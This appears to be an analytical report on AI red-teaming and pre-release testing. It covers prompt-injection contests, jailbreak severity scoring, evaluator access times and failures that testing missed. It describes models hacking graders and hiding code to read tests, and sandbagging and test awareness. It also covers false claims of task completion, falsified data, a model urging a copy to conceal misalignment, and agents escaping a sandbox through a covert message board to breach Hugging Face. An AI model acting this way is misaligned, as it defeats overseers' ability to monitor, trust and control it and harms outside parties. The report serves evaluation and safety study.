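Public contests can attract far more people than a bounty, but the time each person has varies widely. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, more than 2,000 people took 50-minute turns testing eight language models. That was enough time to get a model to state a falsehood or reveal a planted secret, but too short for an attack like the one that took an AISI expert seven hours.

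The security company Gray Swan and AISI ran a contest from 8 March to 6 April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), nearly 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules. The organisers provided 22 models and 44 scenarios, such as getting a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed in every type of behaviour tested. Attacks hidden in material the agent read, such as a web page or an email, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

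These numbers are strong evidence that the agents were vulnerable, but much weaker evidence of how many different weaknesses they had. The 44 scenarios and 22 models made 968 combinations, with an average of about 64 successes each. The $171,800 in prizes partly rewarded the total number of successes, along with speed and being first, and no prize went to anyone for noticing a kind of failure outside the 44 scenarios. A participant who found a working method could profit by adapting it to the next scenario, and many of the successful attacks were variations on common templates.

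A follow-up contest shows how the choice of what to count can hide diminishing returns. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. The number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign of slowing. This looks like the opposite of what Maillart and colleagues found, and of the pattern in the fuzzing studies, where each further bug took more effort to find than the last.

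The results are compatible because the contest counted successful attacks, while the other studies counted distinct bugs or species. The organisers removed an attack as a duplicate only if its text was identical to an earlier one against the same model in the same scenario, so a participant could change a few words and have a second success counted. The number of scenarios with at least one successful attack would have had to level off, because there were only 41 scenarios.

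The contest's rules made attacks easier in some ways than in real life and harder in others. Participants saw the conversation so far and knew exactly which action the agent had to take, whereas a criminal would usually have to discover such details first. But they could insert text in only one place and couldn't respond to what the agent did next. They also had to keep the agent's final message from revealing the attack, since a user who sees nothing odd won't intervene. Dziemian and colleagues describe the results as an upper limit on how vulnerable the agents are to single-turn attacks. The success rates, from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, therefore don't measure how often real attacks would work.

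If participants can choose their targets, they may all attack the most famous model or the weakest one, and the others will look safe because few people tried them. The organisers prevented this by hiding the models' names and showing them to each participant in a different order, so the model that appeared first was effectively random. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers. A scope that lists 13 targets doesn't guarantee that testers will examine all 13, but hiding the names and varying the order is an easy way to make it more likely.

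OpenAI tried a more open design in August 2025, after releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models. It offered $500,000 in prizes for entries describing up to five previously unreported flaws in the smaller model. The organisers suggested topics such as deception and sabotage, but entrants decided what to test and had to argue that their results mattered. Judging such entries takes longer than running a program to check whether an agent has called a forbidden tool, and the results are harder to compare. But the contest could reward entrants for finding failures that were not on OpenAI's list.

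### Why companies exclude jailbreaks

Companies have practical reasons for keeping most jailbreaks out of their public bounties. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant, and expects people to find many minor jailbreaks of Fable 5. Paying for all of them would be expensive and teach Anthropic little. Many jailbreaks also do no real harm. OpenAI's examples are a model that uses rude language or repeats information anyone could find with a search engine. Anthropic kept its 2025 bounty invitation-only so that it could answer participants promptly, which would be difficult if thousands of strangers sent in reports.

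These reasons support ranking jailbreaks by severity more than they support excluding all of them. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, which Anthropic can raise at its discretion but not lower.

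If a jailbreak gives no advantage over existing tools, the scoring stops and the level is 0. This keeps attention on real dangers but makes the result depend on what the reporter tried. Suppose a jailbreak works on a hundred tasks, ten of which only the newest models can do. A reporter who demonstrates it on three easy tasks might get a 0, and nobody would score how widely it works. Anthropic could avoid this by trying each reported jailbreak on some harder tasks before scoring it.

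Outsiders may also disagree with the company about how severe a finding is. Three days after Fable 5's release in June 2026, the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model for everyone. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past the model's safeguards and have it identify weaknesses in software. Anthropic then found that several less capable models could identify the same weaknesses, and called the jailbreak minor. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests. Judging by Anthropic's account, the finding would probably have scored 0 on the company's draft scale, but the resulting suspension lasted more than two weeks.

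### Legal protection and flaw reports

People who test a system uninvited also risk a lawsuit or losing their account. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. Laszka, Zhao and colleagues (2018) carried out the first study of bounty programmes' rules, covering 111 programmes on HackerOne. In slides for a talk that year, Elazari called safe harbour "the exception not the standard" and cited their finding that only 17 of 77 policies from January 2016 had a relevant clause. Programmes usually made clear which systems hunters could attack, but often described the hunters' legal position vaguely or not at all.

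Hunters differ on how much legal safe harbour matters. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (2023), few participants mentioned it unprompted, but they rated it fairly important when the researchers asked them to rank the benefits of bounties. Eight participants recalled legal action against hunters. Others were less worried, and one pointed out that a company would have to prove some sort of damage. Those who fear legal action most may never become bounty hunters, so a survey of hunters could easily understate the problem.

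Anthropic's bounty policy now includes a safe harbour, though Anthropic alone decides whether someone acted in good faith. Because the policy puts jailbreaks out of scope, a researcher who tests the model's behaviour can't be sure the safe harbour applies. Researchers also can't tell anyone else about a flaw until Anthropic confirms in writing that they may. But they can report similar flaws to other companies, which the 2025 contract excerpts from OpenAI don't allow its paid testers to do.

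Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed broader protection in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They argued that AI companies' terms of service discourage honest safety research because they often forbid the methods it requires. They wanted companies to promise not to sue researchers acting in good faith or suspend their accounts. The second promise matters more for AI than for most software, since someone who loses access to a model can no longer test it.

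*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes with a much broader scope than most bounties, and a shared system for passing each report to every company it might affect. The agent contests support the case for a shared system, since Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several developers. The organisers of their contest sent each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open ones, and gave the full set to the British and American government institutes.

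A company can't easily tell a researcher from an attacker when both are asking about nerve agents, which makes it hard to protect researchers' accounts from suspension. A promise never to suspend researchers would be worthless if anyone could claim to be one after the fact. Anthropic's bounty for ordinary software partly solves this by requiring hunters to register with a HackerOne email address and attach their HackerOne username to the requests they send, so Anthropic knows who they are before they find anything. Companies could identify people who test a model's behaviour in the same way, and could still block dangerous answers without closing the account.

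## The record of published tests of frontier models

Before releasing a major model, developers often invite a few outside organisations to test it. The developers describe some of the results in the model's system card, and the testers sometimes publish their own reports. Unlike most entrants in a public contest, these testers often work with unreleased versions and weakened safeguards. Their reports are the best public evidence of the scope that evaluators of frontier models get in practice.

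### Access times from 2024 to early 2026

The older access times come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list by miclchen that quotes system cards and evaluators' reports. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so any important figure is worth checking against the original source. All of these models have since had successors, so the table describes past rather than current practice. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US government's counterpart to AISI.

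| Model (history) | Released | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | One week for most of the work |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo | Less than a week each |
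| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | US CAISI | One week, including at least two or three days of red teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | US CAISI | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Apollo | Less than 12 days; no formal assessment |

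OpenAI's system card gives 15 days for METR's work on o3 and o4-mini, while METR gives three weeks. The figures agree if OpenAI counted working days.

None of these evaluators reported 20 working days of testing, the period that the EU's code treats as appropriate for most evaluations. METR came closest with GPT-5. METR received the first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, 20 working days before the release, and its evaluation took three of those four weeks. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions also made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

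The times give limited information, because a checkpoint that arrives seven days before a launch doesn't give the evaluator seven days of testing, and because miclchen could list only the engagements whose length had been published.

Apollo decided not to provide a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it didn't have enough time. It received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo has indicated that it had less time for testing than those dates suggest. According to the system card, as quoted by miclchen, the experiments Apollo needed would have taken "a significant amount of time" to develop.

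This was probably more useful to readers than a rushed assessment. If Apollo had run whatever tests it had ready and found nothing, the card could have reported that a specialist in AI deception had found no sign of it, and few readers would have known how little that meant. But Anthropic still released Opus 4.6 without Apollo's verdict on whether the model deceives its developers.

### Tests since April 2026

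Reports on more recent tests give more detail about access and findings. The next table draws on OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), and UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). SecureBio is a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks.

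| Model and evaluator | Time | Access | Risks tested | Main finding | Stated limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, SecureBio | 8 days | Two early checkpoints, biology filters off | Biological misuse | Beat all expert scores on knowledge tests | No systematic test of jailbreaks |
| GPT-5.5, Apollo | Not stated | Checkpoint close to the final model, with reasoning | Deception, sandbagging, sabotage | No sandbagging, but some lying about an impossible task | The model often seemed to recognise the test |
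| GPT-5.5, UK AISI | Not stated | Launch version and one with fewer refusals | Hacking ability, cyber safeguards | A universal jailbreak | Could not check the final safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, METR | Not stated | Final version, one without safeguards, raw reasoning | Long software tasks done alone | Estimates from 11 to over 270 hours | No estimate is robust |
| GPT-6 Astra, Apollo | 3 days | Near-final version, with reasoning for 2 days | Deception, sabotage | Falsified data in 0.17% of runs of one task | Low rates are not substantial evidence |
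| GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI | "Limited" | Model with raw reasoning | Attacks outside the task, sabotage, ability to evade monitoring | Attacked outside targets in simulations | Covered a small range of behaviours |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio | 19 days | Several safeguard settings, including none | Biological misuse, safeguards | A gap in the model's own refusals, then a fix | Set out in a separate technical report |
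| GPT-6.2 Astra, UK AISI | Not stated | Cyber safeguards off | Hacking ability | Solved AISI's hardest practice network | Does not reflect the public version |

All eight rows concern OpenAI's models, so they can't represent the whole industry. Only three give a number of days, which a reader needs to judge a result in which testers found little.

### GPT-5.5's good behaviour under test

Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or do badly on purpose to hide an ability. In one test, the model had an incentive to score below 50% on a set of questions, but it got 99.6% right. It was the first OpenAI model Apollo had tested that did not sandbag on any of these tasks.

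However, the model's reasoning traces suggested that it often knew what the test was for. When it had an incentive to do badly, 52% of samples showed at least moderate awareness of an alignment test, compared with 0% without that incentive. Some of the 52% called it a "sandbagging/deception eval". The model therefore seems to have recognised the incentive itself as a sign of a test, which makes its good behaviour weaker evidence of what it would do if it thought the incentive was real.

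The result still has some value, because the model also did well when it didn't mention a test. Even if every wrong answer came from the 48% of samples without clear signs of awareness, the model would have got about 99% of those samples right, assuming all samples counted equally. But it may have recognised the test without writing this down, as Anthropic's work on Mythos Preview suggests a model can.

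A team that saw only GPT-5.5's answers would have reported an excellent score and had little reason to doubt it. Apollo also read the model's reasoning, which gave it good reason to doubt the score, but it could not determine whether that doubt was justified.

Apollo found one clear failure, in which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. Overall, Apollo found no evidence that scheming by GPT-5.5 posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophe than scheming by the earlier models.

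### Jailbreaks, fixes and second tests

AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 took six hours of expert work and succeeded on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied. Because it worked on all of them, it probably works on many others too, so it matters little who chose the requests.

If AISI had failed, the choice of requests would have mattered much more. OpenAI presumably supplied requests that it wanted its safeguards to block. Such a list can show whether the safeguards work as intended, but not whether OpenAI overlooked a dangerous kind of request.

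OpenAI updated the safeguards several times after AISI found the jailbreak. But the version it gave AISI had a configuration problem, so AISI couldn't verify that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI reports that they blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its other external red-teaming campaigns. This is relevant evidence, but it doesn't show that AISI's own method had stopped working. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* argues that the public therefore can't know whether the safeguards are good enough. The configuration problem was apparently an accident, not a term of the engagement. A few more days before the release might have been enough to fix it and retest.

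SecureBio's engagement with GPT-6.2 Astra was long enough for a second test. SecureBio received access on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. With the separate biology filters switched off, an early variant of the model rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then provided an updated variant, which refused every such request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

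This case is some of the best evidence in the record that access affects what testers find, because the variants shared the same checkpoint. Every variant with the full production safeguards refused every screening request. A team with only those variants would have seen no problem, however often it repeated the requests. The gap was still worth closing, because anyone who got past the filters would have met little resistance from the model itself.

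### Cheating in METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR had better access to GPT-5.6 Sol than is usual for a test tied to a release. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards, along with the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up its harness. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire that METR had used in an earlier risk assessment.

METR tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in hours of work by a human expert, that a model completes half the time. But METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR counted such attempts.

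| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although both come from the same runs. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure is reasonable because the model hasn't shown that it can do the task. Counting it as a success is also reasonable, because the model may have been able to do the task honestly, and finding a flaw in the test is itself a skill that could be dangerous. Discarding the attempts avoids choosing between the two, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

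METR considered none of the three estimates a robust measurement. They differ mainly in what they count, so more days of the same testing would not have solved this problem. METR needed tasks that are harder to cheat on.

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, which suggested the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The conclusion is reasonable, but part of the evidence for it came from the company being assessed.

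OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the report. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and it made no changes to its conclusions or tone in response to their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. This may well have included the judgement about automated research, since it relied on the shared scores. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

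METR's engagement focused more on what the model could do than on its alignment. But OpenAI told METR about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model tried to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and disclosed these incidents, because systematic power-seeking would probably have shown up too.

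METR says it could become more worried if future models show much less bad behaviour, because they may have learned to avoid detection. A drop in observed misbehaviour is therefore hard to interpret, since the models may be behaving better or hiding their misbehaviour better. A monitor that catches clumsy misbehaviour may miss skilful misbehaviour, and a test of one model before its release can't show what the monitor missed.

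### Several tests of GPT-6 Astra

The system card for GPT-6 Astra allows a better comparison than most system cards, because several teams tested the same model under different terms. The rates of bad behaviour they found varied widely.

| Test | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks | An action flagged as seriously misaligned | 0.063% |
| Apollo's simulated research task | Falsified data labels | 0.17% |
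| AISI's simulated hacking challenge, with no mention of internet access in the rules | Malicious actions against outside targets | 12% |
| The same challenge, with internet access more explicitly forbidden | The same | 0.4% |

The first three figures measure different things, so averaging them would be misleading. They mainly show that a rate of misbehavior is meaningful only for a specified situation. The last two are easier to compare because AISI changed the wording of the rules but kept the same challenge. Bad runs fell from 60 in 499 to 2 in 500. An evaluator who wrote careful rules could easily have concluded that the model almost never attacks outside targets, while customers who write vaguer rules would see such attacks far more often.

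AISI designed this test only after models had attacked real open-source projects. AISI also notes that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and it is unclear how much this influenced the attacks.

Apollo had only three days, but it could run its tests in bulk and found 17 cases of falsified data in 10,000 runs. With only 100 runs, it would have had about an 84% chance of finding none. More computing can make up for a short engagement when the test already exists, but evaluators still need time to design new tests. Apollo said the low rates it measured were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, because Astra's outputs often indicated awareness of being tested and the engagement was short.

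Two teams also got different results when they tested Astra's hacking ability. Irregular, an AI security company, tried the model on 226 challenges in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, then let it work without guidance. After 29 hours, it broke into a browser build that lacked some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it broke into the official release. It also gained higher privileges on a hardened operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI placed the model at its Critical level for cybersecurity. Someone who had read only Irregular's results might not have expected that rating. The two teams may have used different targets, so time and tools may not explain the whole difference.

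Access may have made a similar difference to the search for jailbreaks. Four private red-teaming organisations could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt, but none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own red-teamers could often also read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. They found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added defences against them. But the internal searches also used at least 200,000 GPU-hours, by OpenAI's partial estimate, and OpenAI may have counted weaker jailbreaks as successes. The card's figures don't show which of these differences explains the results.

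### METR's Frontier Risk Report

A pre-release test examines one model shortly before the public gets it, when the developer's staff may already have used it for months. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) instead assessed companies over a fixed period, 16 February to 16 March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. They also shared non-public information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast AI was improving.

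METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It divided the question into means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means for one that would withstand a serious effort by the company to find it or shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

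METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) draws on much broader evidence than the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation: benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, private incident reports and information about the companies' monitoring. Agents could complete some software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, but were much weaker at stealth and strategic judgement. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Monitoring caught many of these cases, although its quality varied. A METR researcher also worked inside Anthropic for a time to test its monitoring of agents.

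METR thinks periodic assessments of companies are much more promising for judging misalignment than tests of single models at release. METR is judging its own project, but the argument is sound for this kind of risk, because whether an agent could run unnoticed depends on the company's monitors and staff as well as the model, and the same weakness can persist through several releases. The report is less useful for other risks. METR did not set out to establish whether the models would help someone make a weapon or whether an outsider could jailbreak them, so the report can't replace the tests by SecureBio and AISI.

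Its terms gave METR more freedom than the GPT-5.6 Sol agreement did. The companies could decide which of their non-public information METR disclosed, but they had no right to approve the report. They could also leave the project silently at any time before approving disclosures. Four companies finished, but readers can't know whether a fifth withdrew after seeing its private results.

METR acknowledges other compromises. It mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, to protect its working relationships. Readers can reasonably trust the main conclusions, but the companies may look a little better in the report than they did to METR.

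### Why the record cannot prove cause

We can't learn much about the effect of scope by comparing how many failures evaluators found at each level of access in these engagements, because developers choose the scope with the model in mind. Suppose a developer gives evaluators ten days with models it considers dangerous and three days with models it considers safe. Evaluators will report more problems from the longer engagements even if they find nothing in the extra seven days. The bias can also go in the opposite direction if a developer gives less access when it expects embarrassing results.

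The models and tests also change between reports. Apollo has measured how often GPT-5.5 voices awareness of being tested at least three times. The rate is 22.1% in that model's own card and 27.7% in the card for GPT-6 Astra. Forkast, a news site, reports 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint in Apollo's comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 16%. Different tasks, checkpoints and reasoning settings could all have contributed to the spread. Because results for versions of one model vary this much, a difference between two models in separate reports is weak evidence that the models themselves differ.

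Comparisons are more convincing when they hold the model fixed, as in SecureBio's tests with and without filters or AISI's tests under two sets of rules. Such comparisons are still rare in system cards, and nobody assigned the evaluators their terms of engagement at random.

Many engagements are also missing from the record or appear only as a sentence. METR lists 15 reports on its evaluations of models. Twelve of these evaluations were partnerships with developers. The other three had no company involvement, and all were of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. The list has no entry for Claude Mythos 5, although Anthropic cites METR's testing of that model as consistent with its own conclusion about automated AI research. Anthropic's mention is a single sentence that gives little information about the terms of the engagement.

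Sometimes the developer leaves an evaluator out altogether. Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested, so it might well have found one here too. Another outside partner did test Mythos 5.1 and saw it exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed test environment, to read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. The pre-release record for Mythos 5.1 therefore includes a sandbox flaw but no jailbreak from AISI, while the record for GPT-5.5 does include one. That difference reflects who tested each model at least as much as how safe each model is.

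## Failures that testing missed, and whether scope was the cause

Published tests mostly record what testers found. One way to learn what they missed is to check failures that came to light later against the five conditions for a reported finding: the failure had to be on the list, within reach, triggered, recognised and reportable. A wider scope can help testers find a problem, but it can't make anyone act on it, and sometimes the people in charge received enough of a warning and went ahead anyway.

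### GPT-4o's sycophantic update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the update made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In a post-mortem on 2 May, OpenAI described the tests it had run. Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour looked good, and separate safety tests covered serious harms. Experienced staff talked to the model to see what it was like to use. In an A/B test, which compares reactions to two versions, a small group of users seemed to like the new one. The hands-on testing did not explicitly check for sycophancy, and no release test tracked it, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers still said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed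 this against the good results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The testers nearly found the failure even though it was not on the list. They triggered the behaviour, partly recognised it and told the people deciding on the release.

More testing of the same kind would probably not have helped, and might only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. OpenAI traced the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often reward agreement. The A/B test also measured what users liked, so a flattering model was likely to do well in it.

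The scope and the decision to launch are hard to separate here, because the scope affected how much the testers' unease counted. A remark that a model feels off doesn't count for much against several good scores. If OpenAI had measured sycophancy and agreed on a limit beforehand, the same behaviour would have failed a test.

OpenAI later promised to add sycophancy to its release tests, and to block a release over a behaviour problem even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good. The second promise is probably more useful against unforeseen problems, since nobody can set a test threshold for a problem they haven't thought of.

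### Harm in long conversations

When Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023, users soon posted conversations in which it had become hostile or strangely emotional. Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, talked to it for about two hours, and it told him it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model or draw it into a tone Microsoft hadn't intended. The company also said it had not fully envisioned people using the chatbot for social entertainment.

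Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things would be impossible to discover in the lab. That seems overstated, because a tester can easily have a two-hour conversation in an afternoon. It is harder to guess which long conversations to have, and a team that imagines people asking a search engine for facts has little reason to spend two hours asking it about its feelings. Testing therefore seems to have missed the failure at the first condition, and perhaps also at the third if testers rarely kept a conversation going that long.

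Microsoft's first fix was to limit conversations to five turns. This made the product safer by preventing the long conversations in which it had failed, though Microsoft soon began to relax the limit.

How testers divide their time between short and long conversations can greatly affect whether they find a failure. Suppose a chatbot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a dangerous reply in each of the first 20 exchanges, and that this chance doubles after every 20 exchanges. A team that checks 1,000 opening replies has about a 10% chance of seeing a dangerous one. If it instead checks 1,000 replies across ten conversations of 100 exchanges each, the chance is about 46%. Long conversations would be a waste of effort if the risk didn't grow, but testers have to hold some to find out whether it does.

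In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade in long ones. It gave the example of a model that correctly suggests a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. It published the statement on the day the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company. OpenAI wrote that it had learned about the weakness over time, so the statement doesn't establish whether its earlier tests missed the problem or found it and left it unsolved.

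The record is clearer for emotional reliance, which means depending on a chatbot in a way that harms someone's wellbeing or relationships. In October 2025, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to the baseline safety tests for future models. But its GPT-4o system card, published in August 2024, had already reported that people in early testing, including red teaming, used language that suggested they were forming a bond with the model. One told it that this was their last day together. OpenAI said these cases seemed harmless but called for research into the effects of longer use.

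The testers had noticed a sign of the problem, and OpenAI had published it, about 14 months before emotional reliance became a standard test. By then, the main obstacle wasn't a failure to think of the risk. Some of the delay is understandable, because a warm goodbye isn't evidence of harm, and a useful test needs a definition of unhealthy reliance that clinicians can apply consistently.

A short engagement would also have had trouble measuring users' emotional attachment. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of users in a given week showed signs of heightened attachment. That would be 1.2 million of 800 million weekly users. A team that watched 50 typical users for a week would have about a 7% chance of seeing at least one.

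### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, an OpenAI test itself caused harm. The company was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model must break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI wanted to measure how well several models could hack and decide what safeguards they would need, so it ran them without the usual ones. The models worked as agents in sandboxes with no general internet access, but they could download software through an internal service.

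OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents used that service to exchange messages and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for ways to cheat on the benchmark. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. Many recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but continued.

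The table combines the dates in OpenAI's summary with those in OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | During training, left messages for one another and reached the internet | An internal team saw an agent doing both |
| 26 and 27 June | Gained administrator access to the download service during an ExploitGym run | Responders traced an alert to the run; on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
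| 4 to 7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Found the compromise, blocked the known routes and resumed cyber evaluations |
| 8 to 13 July | Set up a new message board, reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the attack |
| 16 to 21 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | Investigated an alert on 19 July, found the link to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed it on 21 July |

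Hugging Face had announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

OpenAI found that it had run this evaluation without its production safeguards or the monitors that read models' reasoning. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That probably slightly overstates what monitoring would have achieved in July, because OpenAI has since improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

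The tasks also contributed. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness, according to METR. Agents with an impossible task had no honest way to succeed, and OpenAI found that they rarely gave up.

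Someone who read only the scores would have seen some tasks solved and no sign of a break-in at another company. Many agents had worked out the hidden string by cheating, days before the attack on Hugging Face ended. They carried on because they believed the grader would also check how they had obtained the string. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

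Of the five conditions, only triggering clearly held throughout. Unauthorised internet access was on the sandbox designers' list, but ExploitGym didn't score it. The evidence was available in the agents' reasoning, but no monitor was reading it. Responders recognised a security problem in the software but didn't appreciate what the agents' behaviour meant. The team that saw the messages in May didn't get that information to the leaders who handled the July outage, or at least OpenAI says its significance was not apparent to them.

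### The limits of METR's investigation

METR's investigation was also limited in scope. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and the two organisations agreed on seven questions. OpenAI had proposed one of them, which asked whether the benchmark contributed to the behaviour. The agreement left out the earlier incidents in training, the effectiveness of the safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation. The independent evidence is therefore strong on what the agents did, but the account of what staff knew in May comes from OpenAI.

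More time improved the findings. OpenAI first planned for METR and Redwood to spend two days on site with about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later invited them back twice and provided a much fuller set, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators did not learn until the third visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was an agent's name. If they had stopped after two days, they would have misunderstood who was organising much of the work.

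Even six days were too few to read everything, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse the transcripts. METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying, and could not rule out that Sol had lied. Agents had also created false records of actions in at least 96 of the transcripts while testing ways to deceive the grader. The false records METR found were small and obvious, but more skilful forgeries would have been harder to find.

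### Apollo's argument about final checkpoints

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues for testing models earlier in training. It appeared on 5 July, before the incident became public and on the day OpenAI took the compromised download service offline. The paper concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer doesn't want. Apollo reasons that a scheming model can evade tests of its final checkpoint only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and its reasoning is too obscure for testers to predict what it would do in other situations. Such a model might have been easier to catch earlier in training, before it learned to hide its tendency to scheme.

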